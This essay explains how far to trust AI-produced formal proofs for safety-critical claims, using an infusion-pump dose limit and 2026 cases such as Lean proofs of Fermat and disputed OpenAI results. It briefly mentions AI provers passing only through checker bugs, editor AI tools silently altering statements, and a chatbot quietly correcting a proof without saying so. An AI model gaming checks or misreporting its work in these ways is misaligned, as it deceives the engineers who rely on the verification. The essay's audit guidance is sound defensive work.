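# How far to trust a safety-critical conclusion that a program has proved

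## What you learn when a program reports a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or device does what its designers require, with a computer checking each step. A proof covers every situation that the mathematical description of the design allows, while a test covers only some of the situations the design will meet, so engineers use formal verification where a rare failure could kill someone. Mathematicians use the same software to check theorems, and much of the best recent evidence about how far to trust it comes from them.

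Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The pump must never deliver more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes. Its engineers write a mathematical model of the pump and its control code, write the limit as a sentence in a formal language, and run a *proof-search program* (software that looks for a proof, in this case an AI model). The program prints "proved" and saves a file of four million lines. One engineer now has to sign the release that sends the pump to hospitals. The *conclusion* is the claim she would be acting on, "this pump cannot overdose a patient". The *formal statement* is the sentence the program worked on. She has learned something about the formal statement, and she needs to know how much of it applies to the conclusion.

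### Derivations and kernels

A formal system consists of a language that determines which strings of symbols count as sentences, starting sentences called axioms, and rules for writing new sentences from old ones. A *derivation* is a list of sentences in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence is a *theorem* of the system.

Here is a complete derivation in a toy system for the pump's lockout. F stands for "the counter shows 10 ml in the past 60 minutes", L for "the lockout is on" and M for "the motor is off". A → B means "if A then B", and ¬A means "not A". The system has two axioms and two rules. The chaining rule allows A → C to be derived from A → B and B → C. The reversal rule allows ¬B → ¬A to be derived from A → B.

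1. F → L (axiom)
2. L → M (axiom)
3. F → M (chaining, lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬M → ¬F (reversal, line 3)

The theorem on line 4 is that if the motor is not off, the counter does not show 10 ml. A program checks line 3 by comparing symbols. It confirms that the right half of line 1 matches the left half of line 2, and that line 3 joins the left half of line 1 to the right half of line 2. This check does not depend on what the symbols mean. If line 3 were M → F, the comparison would fail and the program would reject the list. But if a pump's lockout relay has jammed, line 2 is false for that pump, and all four lines still pass.

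The real limit is more complicated to state and prove. Let V(t) be the volume in ml that the pump in the model has delivered by minute t. The formal statement is that V(t + 60) − V(t) ≤ 10 for every t ≥ 0. A derivation of that statement has to work through arithmetic, logic and the effect of every instruction in the control code, in steps about as small as the four above.

Nobody writes such a derivation by hand. A *proof assistant* is software that lets a person or an AI model write higher-level instructions, such as "simplify this" or "split into cases", and expands them into a derivation. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, stresses that this script of instructions is only a way of finding a derivation, not a derivation itself. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000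 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

A proof assistant checks proofs with a small component called the *kernel*. The script, the search tools and the AI model can all be wrong, but the kernel still has to accept each step. Kernels have bugs too, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of them found in Lean's kernel that year. So the result depends on a *trusted base*, which includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the hardware it runs on and the axioms.

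### Searching and checking

Finding a derivation is hard because at every line many rules apply to many earlier lines, and most choices lead nowhere. For systems that include ordinary arithmetic, no program can determine for every sentence whether a derivation exists. Checking a derivation only requires going through its lines in order. Pollack (1998), in *computer proofs*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, observed that the *checker*, the program that accepts or rejects a finished derivation, stays simple however long the proof grows. He argued that this leaves a person far less to understand, though he claimed no absolute certainty for the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for checking machine code in which all the trusted software, including the logic and the definition of safety, comes to under 2,700 lines.

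The search for a proof can be disorganized and include mistakes without making the result less reliable, because every line of the finished proof must satisfy the same rules as if a careful mathematician had written it. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Many copies of the model worked on it in parallel as agents. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a number of early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and leftovers from those attempts make up about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate. On the third day one agent was planning a step based on a false claim until another agent pointed out the mistake. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last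 Theorem in Lean* reproduces this episode from the agent's own reasoning.

To trust the derivation, the engineer at the pump company doesn't need to judge whether the AI model is honest or understands pumps. The vendor could even keep the model secret and publish only the checker. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn claims this advantage for every program whose answers come with checkable evidence.

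A simple check can still take a lot of computing power. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer checkers gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But when Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London tried to compile the Fermat proof, which includes expanding the scripts, his machine ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. You also learn very little from a failed search for a proof. If the program had run for a month and printed nothing, the pump might be unsafe, or it might be safe and the proof hard to find.

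### A bare "yes" and a derivation

The program might also have printed "proved" and saved no file, as many verification tools do. These tools pass the problem to a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. For the pump, the constraints would describe a run in which more than 10 ml flows within 60 minutes. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it can supply the run for an engineer to replay on a bench. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such run exists, so there is nothing to inspect, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. The company hopes for "unsatisfiable", but that result depends entirely on the solver being right, and Philipp found four solvers that can report it wrongly.

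A certificate fixes this. It is a derivation in a format designed for quick checking. Philipp gives a small example with two true-or-false variables, x and y. The first four lines are the constraints, and the last two are the certificate.

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. contradiction (hint: 5, 3, 4)

Line 5 holds because if x were false, line 1 would force y to be true and line 2 would fail, so x must be true. Line 6 holds because, with x true from line 5, line 3 forces y to be true and line 4 fails, so no assignment satisfies all four constraints. The hints list the lines in the order they are used, so the checker doesn't have to search, and anyone who doubts the solver can repeat the check by hand.

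Mathematics has already been through this change. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, with a program that worked through a finite set of cases too large for anyone to check by hand. Doubters had to trust that program, which was written for this one proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose proof-checking kernel checks. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) treats this shift as the answer to the doubters.

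Some kernels also report only that a proof succeeded. In Robin Milner's design for the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF, the kernel carries out every step of the derivation but keeps only the theorem. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, does not oppose the design but grants that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because it produces nothing for an independent program to check. The pump company, by contrast, has the file and can give it to somebody who distrusts both the program and the company.

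### Proofs too long to read

Proofs produced by programs can now be so long that an engineer with a release to sign will not read them. In 2012 an automated prover helped settle a question in algebra with a proof of over 30,000 lines, which Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, thought surely no human would ever read in full. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines of script, as Hales reports. More recently, AI models have taken over the writing. Claude wrote the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof between 7 and 17 August 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 4 September; people contributed a one-line statement of the goal and occasional remarks on priorities. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on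 the distribution of prime numbers, in 17,374,215 lines of Lean written with Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers, as Fukui notes. A rewrite on 25 November cut it to 112,827 lines, which is still more than 2,000 pages at fifty lines a page. AI models are also proving software correct. Early in 2026 a general-purpose model converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, told an audience that March. In May *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) described AI provers producing correctness proofs for production cryptographic code.

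### What has to hold before "proved" supports the conclusion

Between the printed word and the claim that the pump cannot overdose a patient stand five conditions, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. The formal statement says what the engineers meant. A sentence that limited the dose per clock hour, for instance, would permit 20 ml in the few minutes around noon.
2. The derivation is genuine. Every line follows from the axioms by the rules, and the last line is the formal statement that the engineers wrote.
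3. What the system proves is true. Logicians call such a system *sound*. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one about the pump, and Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness.
4. The assumptions about the device hold. V(t) is a quantity in a model, and the model may contain no worn seals and no drifting clock.
5. The engineer is justified in relying on all this without having read the proof. Philosophers call whatever justifies a belief its *warrant*, and here the warrant cannot be that she followed the argument.

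The Riemann proof shows how much of this list a determined effort can cover. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the formal statement, that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and that several checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be incapable of accepting a false proof. This covers the statement and the derivation, and much of the question of soundness. But the Riemann hypothesis is not about physical equipment. For the pump, rechecking the file with every existing checker would add nothing to what anyone knows about the seals. Paulson makes the related point that definitions in mathematics mostly come ready-made, whereas the fit between a formal definition and a real-world constraint is inherently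 imprecise.

Pollack opened his 1997 paper by imagining that someone hands over a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, too long for a reader to follow with confidence. The reader then has two questions. A machine can answer "Is it a theorem?", and a reader who has understood a simple checker has reason to believe the answer. The second question, "What theorem is it?", requires comparing the formal statement with an idea in somebody's head, which no machine can do. The reader therefore still has to read the assumptions, the formal statement and the definitions on which it depends, but can skip the lemmas because the checker has verified them. For the pump that might mean reading a few hundred lines out of four million, and the engineer should do so before she spends any effort on the rest.

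## Check what was proved: does the formal statement match the conclusion?

Suppose the engineer opens the file and finds the clock-hour version of the dose limit, with time counted in minutes from midnight:

V(60k + 60) − V(60k) ≤ 10 for every whole number k ≥ 0.

Each value of k selects one clock hour, so k = 13 gives the hour from 13:00 to 14:00. Suppose the pump delivers 10 ml between 13:50 and 14:00 and another 10 ml between 14:00 and 14:10. Each clock hour then contains only 10 ml, so the sentence holds even though the patient has received 20 ml in 20 minutes.

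Anyone who reads "10 ml per hour" in a requirements document could formalize it as a limit of 10 ml in each clock hour. If the program has proved that statement, rechecking the four million lines of the proof will confirm it every time. But the engineer signing the release wants a stronger limit of 10 ml in any 60 minutes. A 60-minute period overlaps at most two clock hours, so the proved statement implies only that the pump can never deliver more than 20 ml in 60 minutes. If that amount were harmless to every patient, she could sign the release on that basis.

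### How a formal statement goes wrong

For safety, the main worry is a formal statement that is weaker than the conclusion, because it is easier to prove and the program still prints "proved". A statement that is too strong will often be false, and then the search fails because a sound system cannot derive it.

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that is too strong on Xena. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody will ever prove it. It still compiles, because compiling shows only that a statement is well formed. The mistake is in the *domain*, the values a variable can take. For the pump, a wrong domain could easily make the statement too weak. Suppose the statement is correctly written as V(t + 60) − V(t) ≤ 10, but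 t can only be a whole number of minutes. The pump could then deliver 10 ml in the half-minute before 13:01 and 10 ml in the half-minute after 14:00. The hour starting 30 seconds after 13:00 would contain 20 ml, but the statement would still hold because no hour starting on a whole minute contains both doses.

The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. "For every patient there is a dose that the pump never exceeds" is true of almost any pump, because the dose can be 10 ml for one patient and 500 ml for the next. A safety limit needs the other order, "there is a dose that the pump never exceeds for any patient." *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) recounts a slip of this sort in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, from a 2017 note by Scharf. Hales bounds the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 +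 c/r, where the number c can depend on the packing, while the intended statement has one c for all packings. The slip does little harm, because c/r still approaches zero for any single packing as the ball grows, so the familiar conjecture, which is about density in the limit, still follows. But the proved statement doesn't give a bound at a fixed radius that covers every packing. Hales had deliberately chosen the version with finite balls, and declared it, so somebody also had to check informally that it implies the version about the limit.

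A formal statement can look correct and still not match the conclusion because of how its terms are defined. Many people have used and corrected the definitions in Mathlib, but a definition that an author writes for a single proof has not had that scrutiny. Suppose the pump's file defines V(t) as the volume from the programmed infusion and leaves out the extra doses that a patient gets by pressing a button. Then a proof that V(t + 60) − V(t) ≤ 10 does not establish that limit for the total volume the patient receives.

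Default values make this worse. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses this function to define n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean sets n to 0 anyway and accepts a proof of an identity about 1/(n + 1), although n is undefined in the original text. Lean also sets the supremum, or least upper bound, of a set of real numbers to 0 when the set has no upper bound. So if the engineers write the limit as "the supremum of V(t + 60) − V(t) is at most 10", a pump whose hourly dose grew without bound would satisfy it.

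Sometimes the code proves only a special case of what the paper claims. One of the papers in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, with no restrictions. Buzzard reports that the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A more recent case concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. OpenAI posted six papers dated 4 December 2026 that disprove it and claim, among other things, that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the broader claims still depend on the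 papers. A safety limit has to hold in every case it covers, so a proof for one syringe size doesn't establish the limit for the others.

Finally, a theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true but useless when nothing satisfies A. Suppose someone avoids dealing with stalls by assuming that the pump's motor always runs at 0.2 ml a minute or faster. At that rate the counter reaches 10 ml within 50 minutes and the control code stops the motor, which contradicts the assumption. No run of the pump satisfies the assumption, so the program can prove that every such run stays within 10 ml, or even within 1 ml. Theorems like this occur in practice. The Chinese news article *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) mentions an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including empty theorems, false statements and unreliable axioms, all in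 material that had passed the machine check.

### How much there is to read

Of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of those 290, or roughly one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it always did, and some of the code covers only intermediate results. But a reader who takes "comes with a Lean proof" to mean that the main theorem was proved in Lean will be wrong about those 38 papers.

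Checking whether the formal statement matches the conclusion takes relatively little reading, but it requires expertise. Kallel and El Louadi measured an earlier release of ten results, which OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 with the statements and proofs in separate files. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one per cent of the total, though bytes are a crude measure of reading effort. One of the statements, discussed next, has 223 lines. The statement files introduce 218 local definitions to support 38 theorem statements, often for notions that already have a standard meaning. For example, a result about the difficulty of the closest vector problem, on which some modern cryptography depends, comes with its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the usual one, which requires knowing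 both the field and Lean. OpenAI's metadata lists the release as "agent-reviewed", but as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, that does not prove that no human read the statements.

Other statements are far longer. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

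This argument has some force for a classification, though it sounds circular. If a definition described the wrong group, a real one would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The argument fails for an upper limit on a dose, because nearly every mistake that weakens the limit leaves a statement that is still true and easier to prove. The program's success therefore gives the pump company no reason to think the limit was stated correctly.

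### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The 223-line statement concerns a conjecture about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, a larger object built from it, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that a group shares its algebra with no other group if it meets two conditions. It must be ICC, meaning that each element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and it must have property (T), a form of rigidity in how the group can act on certain spaces. OpenAI's August release contained a counterexample with 37,000 lines of Lean.

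A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. As 梦晨 describes it, Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups meets neither condition and offered three possible explanations: the code's property (T) is not the real one, the proof covers only part of the group, or the group in the code is not the one in the accompanying text. Nielsen had also checked the objections in Lean. In the abstract, which the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted in September, Nielsen concludes that the conjecture remains open. So both sides had code that Lean accepted. The two results are consistent if the files are about different objects, and finding out whether they are requires reading the definitions.

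Kallel and El Louadi, who take no side on the mathematics, did read the formal statement, which includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. They still think that nobody can settle the dispute from the statement alone, because the doubt is about whether the lemmas apply to the group that OpenAI constructed. That seems too pessimistic. If the lemmas covered only part of the group, a working kernel would reject the derivation. And any pair of groups that meets the conditions refutes the conjecture, even if it isn't the pair in the text. The definitions could still be wrong. Kallel and El Louadi note that the file's definition of property (T) considers only spaces in the same "universe" as the group (Lean sorts collections into universes by size), and they leave it to experts to decide whether this matters. For a countable group it is harmless, because the group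 carries any one vector to only countably many others, and the space these generate has a copy in the smallest universe.

By late August, an OpenAI mathematician had publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory. Others doubted that the critique author's institution was more than a website. Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and explained what they mean.

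Other counterexamples also refute the conjecture. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups, found largely by AI tools and written up in draft by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and thanks several specialists for their comments. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* gives another pair, built from 4 × 4 integer matrices. Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open is therefore wrong. Another counterexample doesn't by itself show that the formal statement in OpenAI's file is correct. But Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T) and explains how their construction differs from the new one. According to MathWorld, a reference site, OpenAI's groups also answer a further question about how many groups can share one algebra.

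### A different proof and a different statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. There is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ.

Lemma 8.6 of the paper estimates the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, it uses m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it proves less. A later bound on the effect of pressure also differs between the paper and the Lean code, in both the formula and the method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they conclude that it doesn't guarantee that the written argument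 is correct. They don't claim that the written argument is wrong.

They illustrate the distinction with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. This proves the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

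This kind of mismatch is mostly harmless for the engineer at the pump company, because she is relying on the dose limit and not on the vendor's memo about why it holds. It would matter if she chose the tubing based on another claim in the memo, such as that the flow never exceeds 2 ml a minute. Lean may have checked a weaker claim or none at all. But a mismatch in the dose limit itself would leave her without a proof of what she needs.

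Navier–Stokes also shows that a formal statement can match the written problem and still miss what people wanted. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI says it established statements C and D of the official problem. Statement C allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no such force, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, and three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method needs one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem is not. The official wording dates from 2000, and few people had considered that blow-up might require a force.

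The pump has the same weakness even with a perfect formal statement. "Never more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes" limits volume, but the conclusion is that the pump cannot overdose a patient. With a concentrated drug or a small child, 5 ml might be an overdose. Either somebody with clinical knowledge has to set the limit for each drug and patient group, or the engineer has to settle for a narrower conclusion about volume.

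### Can a program certify the match?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem. In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, a paper on the grammar of AI-generated text, Pareschi (2026) accepts their reading of the Navier–Stokes case ("compilation certifies composition, not correspondence") and treats the general result as a mathematically proven reason for caution. The result sounds as if it rules out ever being sure about the pump, so it needs a closer look.

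The result starts from a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other variables. For each polynomial, one can try to define a number as the least n for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers, but such an n doesn't always exist. A faithful translator should translate a text that uses this number only if the number exists. The theorem is that no program can correctly determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether the number exists, even with an oracle that determines whether any given program halts. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

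The theorem is about one program that must always answer, for an infinite family of statements, so it doesn't show that any particular statement is hard to check. Bastounis and colleagues settle their own example, x + y = n, in one line. The theorem also doesn't cover a translator that sometimes replies "I can't tell". The search for derivations has a similar limit, and people prove theorems anyway. The result is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises a translator that never fails, but no reason to doubt the pump's dose limit, which the engineer can read.

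Kallel and El Louadi give an argument that does apply to a single statement, adapted from one James Fetzer made in 1988 about programs and physical machines. Call the formal statement S and what the engineers mean Q. A program can formally compare S with Q only if Q is also in a formal language, so somebody writes a formal version, S′. Somebody then has to determine whether S′ matches Q, which is the original question again. A third formal text would only postpone it. The process ends when a person judges, without a proof, that some formal text means what the engineers had in mind.

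This is hard to fault as an argument about derivations, since nothing a kernel accepts can end the regress. But Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion that the last step must be an unaided human judgement doesn't follow. An AI model can compare an English sentence with a Lean one and give an opinion, which is fallible evidence, much like a colleague's. The record of such opinions so far is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a member of the Lean community quoted by Bastounis and colleagues looked at it and could not find a single one without a fatal error. But when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies, it explained each in a little over three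 minutes, though they had told it where to look.

### Testing a formal statement

Despite the regress, a great deal can be checked before the final judgement. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, thinks the match is generally not a big concern when the statement is elementary, but needs a careful audit when the statement builds on complex machinery. The pump's limit is one short line, but it depends on V, which is not simple at all. Four kinds of test are useful here.

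The engineer can test the formal statement on small cases by writing down a few delivery schedules, deciding which are dangerous and checking whether the statement rules those out. A schedule with 10 ml on each side of 14:00 exposes the clock-hour mistake, because the statement permits that schedule. A steady 0.2 ml a minute doesn't expose it, because that comes to 12 ml in every hour, which both the right statement and the wrong one forbid. A few chosen cases can miss a mistake, so it helps to have a computer generate thousands of random schedules and compare the formal statement with a simple program that adds up the dose in every 60-minute window. Schedules that include button presses would show that V leaves those doses out.

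The proof-search program can also look for a proof that the formal statement is false. This would catch the faulty Fermat sentence in moments, but not the clock-hour limit, which is true of the pump. It is more useful to give the program only the assumptions and have it look for a contradiction. It would find one in the assumptions about the motor that never runs slower than 0.2 ml a minute, and the engineer would know that the theorem is empty because no pump can satisfy its assumptions. A failed search is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent. The engineer can prove that they are by showing one ordinary run of the pump that satisfies them all.

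*Known consequences.* If the pump never delivers more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes, it never delivers more than 10 ml in any 20 minutes. The engineer can ask for a proof that this follows from the formal statement, leaving out the control code. With the code included, the proof might succeed only because this pump behaves better than the statement requires. The 20-minute limit does not follow from the clock-hour sentence, and a search for a counterexample finds the two doses around 14:00. The choice of consequence matters again, because both versions imply at most 240 ml from one midnight to the next. The clock-hour sentence would therefore have passed a test based on the daily total.

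*Two independent formalisations.* A second team writes the dose limit in Lean without seeing the first team's version, and the program tries to prove that each version implies the other. Suppose one team writes the limit for each clock hour and the other writes it for every 60-minute window. The window version implies the clock-hour version, because each clock hour is one of the windows. The proof in the other direction fails, so the teams have to discuss the difference. If each team also writes its own definition of V, the comparison can also reveal the missing button doses. This is the strongest of the four tests, because it misses a mistake only if both teams make it. Both could well make the same mistake if they start from a document that gives the limit as "10 ml per hour". It would be better to give them the clinical reason for the limit, with a few examples of schedules that would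 harm a patient, and let each team state the rule in its own words.

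## Check the proof again: other checkers, axioms and the record of errors

Suppose the engineers have corrected the dose limit so that it covers every dose in any 60 minutes, and the proof-search program has printed "proved" again. The engineer now needs to know whether the new four-million-line file is a derivation of the new sentence. She can learn a lot about that without reading the file.

The Lean Language Reference gives instructions for rechecking a proof in *Validating a Lean Proof*. It distinguishes honest proofs, whose writers want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Even without bad intentions, an AI model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may end up with a proof that passes only because of a bug in the checker. For any proof that might be malicious,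 the current edition recommends always using the strictest check, a tool called comparator. The steps below lead up to it.

### Rechecking the pump's proof

The engineer first writes the dose limit and its definitions in her own file. She then rebuilds the proof from the vendor's source code, rather than using the compiled files, in a sandbox, which isolates whatever runs inside it from the rest of the computer. She needs the sandbox because building a Lean file runs any code the file contains. If hostile code takes over the machine, she can't trust any later check run on it.

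Rebuilding detects a proof that doesn't compile and any gap in the main theorem itself, but it can miss a gap elsewhere. Lean lets a writer skip a step by typing "sorry", and the editor still shows its blue check marks next to a theorem if the gap is in a lemma that the theorem uses. Lean's own tools have also reported success wrongly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a search command that, before version 4.20.0, could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked and without showing the usual warning about gaps.

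The next step is to list the axioms on which the theorem depends. A Lean proof normally uses at most three, which allow it to treat equivalent statements as equal, to choose an element from any collection that has one, and to treat related objects as the same. Anything else on the list needs an explanation. Lean turns each "sorry" into an axiom, so if the vendor's model skipped the lemma that the lockout stops the motor, the list shows it. Any axiom the vendor added, such as "the motor never runs faster than 2 ml a minute", appears under its own name.

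Some entries on the list come from calculations. Lean can compile and run a calculation, which is much faster than working through it in the kernel, and accept the result as an axiom. Since version 4.29.0, each such calculation adds its own axiom to the list. The pump's proof could easily contain some of these axioms, because one of Lean's standard tools for reasoning about fixed-length binary numbers works this way, and control code is full of such numbers. The Lean developers regard the tool as generally trustworthy, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, and external checkers can't recheck these steps because they have no access to the compiler. The engineer should ask the vendor for a proof that avoids these steps, even if it is longer.

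The list of axioms can't show that the kernel accepted an invalid step, and the command that prints the list can have errors too. In the proof assistant Rocq, the corresponding command can fail to report that someone switched off a consistency check. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how a proof of a false statement can then pass the audit, although Rocq's separate checker rejects the file.

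That is a good reason to check the derivation outside the system that produced it. Comparator builds the proof in the sandbox and exports the derivation as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it validates the format, runs the derivation through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the one in the engineer's file. The engineer also specifies which axioms to permit. An older tool, lean4checker, runs the compiled files through the kernel again. This catches theorems that code added without a kernel check, but it assumes the files' format is valid, and an attacker can forge that format.

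Comparing the theorem with the engineer's own file also guards against hidden changes to its meaning. Lean lets a file define new notation, so the vendor's file could change what "≤" means in the dose limit while the line on her screen still looked right. This could also happen by accident. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, warns that some AI tools built into code editors may change statements and definitions as well as proofs.

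The last step is to run the exported derivation through a checker that somebody else wrote. The main one for Lean is Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust. A second checker can expose an error in Lean's kernel, which would otherwise accept the same bad step every time. Nanoda is optional, and it is off in the sample configuration that Lean publishes for comparator, so the engineer has to make sure it is switched on. Even then, the result depends on whether Lean's logic is sound, whether comparator and its sandbox work correctly, and whether at least one of the checkers would reject a false proof that the others accept. None of these steps detects a wrong formal statement.

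### Why simple checkers help

Pollack proposed this kind of independent checking in 1997, partly to answer a 1979 objection by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, as colleagues read it, and that a machine-checked proof can't gain trust this way, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed about ordinary proofs but thought the objection overlooked the checkers.

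He proposed answering the first of his two questions, "Is it a theorem?", with checkers so simple that anyone who understands the logic can write one. Experts can then review each checker, compare it with others and test it on old proofs. If they come to trust a few such checkers, those can be used on every new proof in that logic. Many people may therefore have read and used the program that checks the pump's derivation, even though nobody has read the derivation itself.

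This only works if the checker is small. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM. Moore said that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs.

Milner's Edinburgh LCF showed how to keep the critical part small inside a large system. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that the programming language has a special type for theorems, and only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create values of that type. The rest of the system may contain thousands of lines of search code with any number of mistakes, but that code can create a theorem only by calling those functions. Its mistakes can still prevent it from finding a proof.

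Pollack also thought it unlikely that a faulty compiler or processor would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would wrongly agree. But an error in the checker itself will be present on every machine that runs it. If the pump company has one free afternoon, it should therefore run a second checker on the same computer before running Lean's kernel on a second one.

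### Certificates from solvers

The same approach works for solvers that supply certificates. One example is the question of whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The triple 3, 4, 5 would need both colours, and so would 5, 12, 13. Such a colouring would also work on every finite stretch of the numbers, so a solver can show that none exists by finding one stretch that can't be coloured this way.

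Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) report in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that a solver running on 800 cores solved the problem in about two days. The answer was "unsatisfiable", so they also produced and checked a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

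Later that year another team repeated the work with a checker that it had formally verified. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that the problem was divided into 1,000,000 cases, which took 508 CPU days to solve. Converting the proofs into a more detailed format took another 871 CPU days, and the detailed proofs filled 389 terabytes. The checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and 2,608 CPU days to confirm that each case is impossible.

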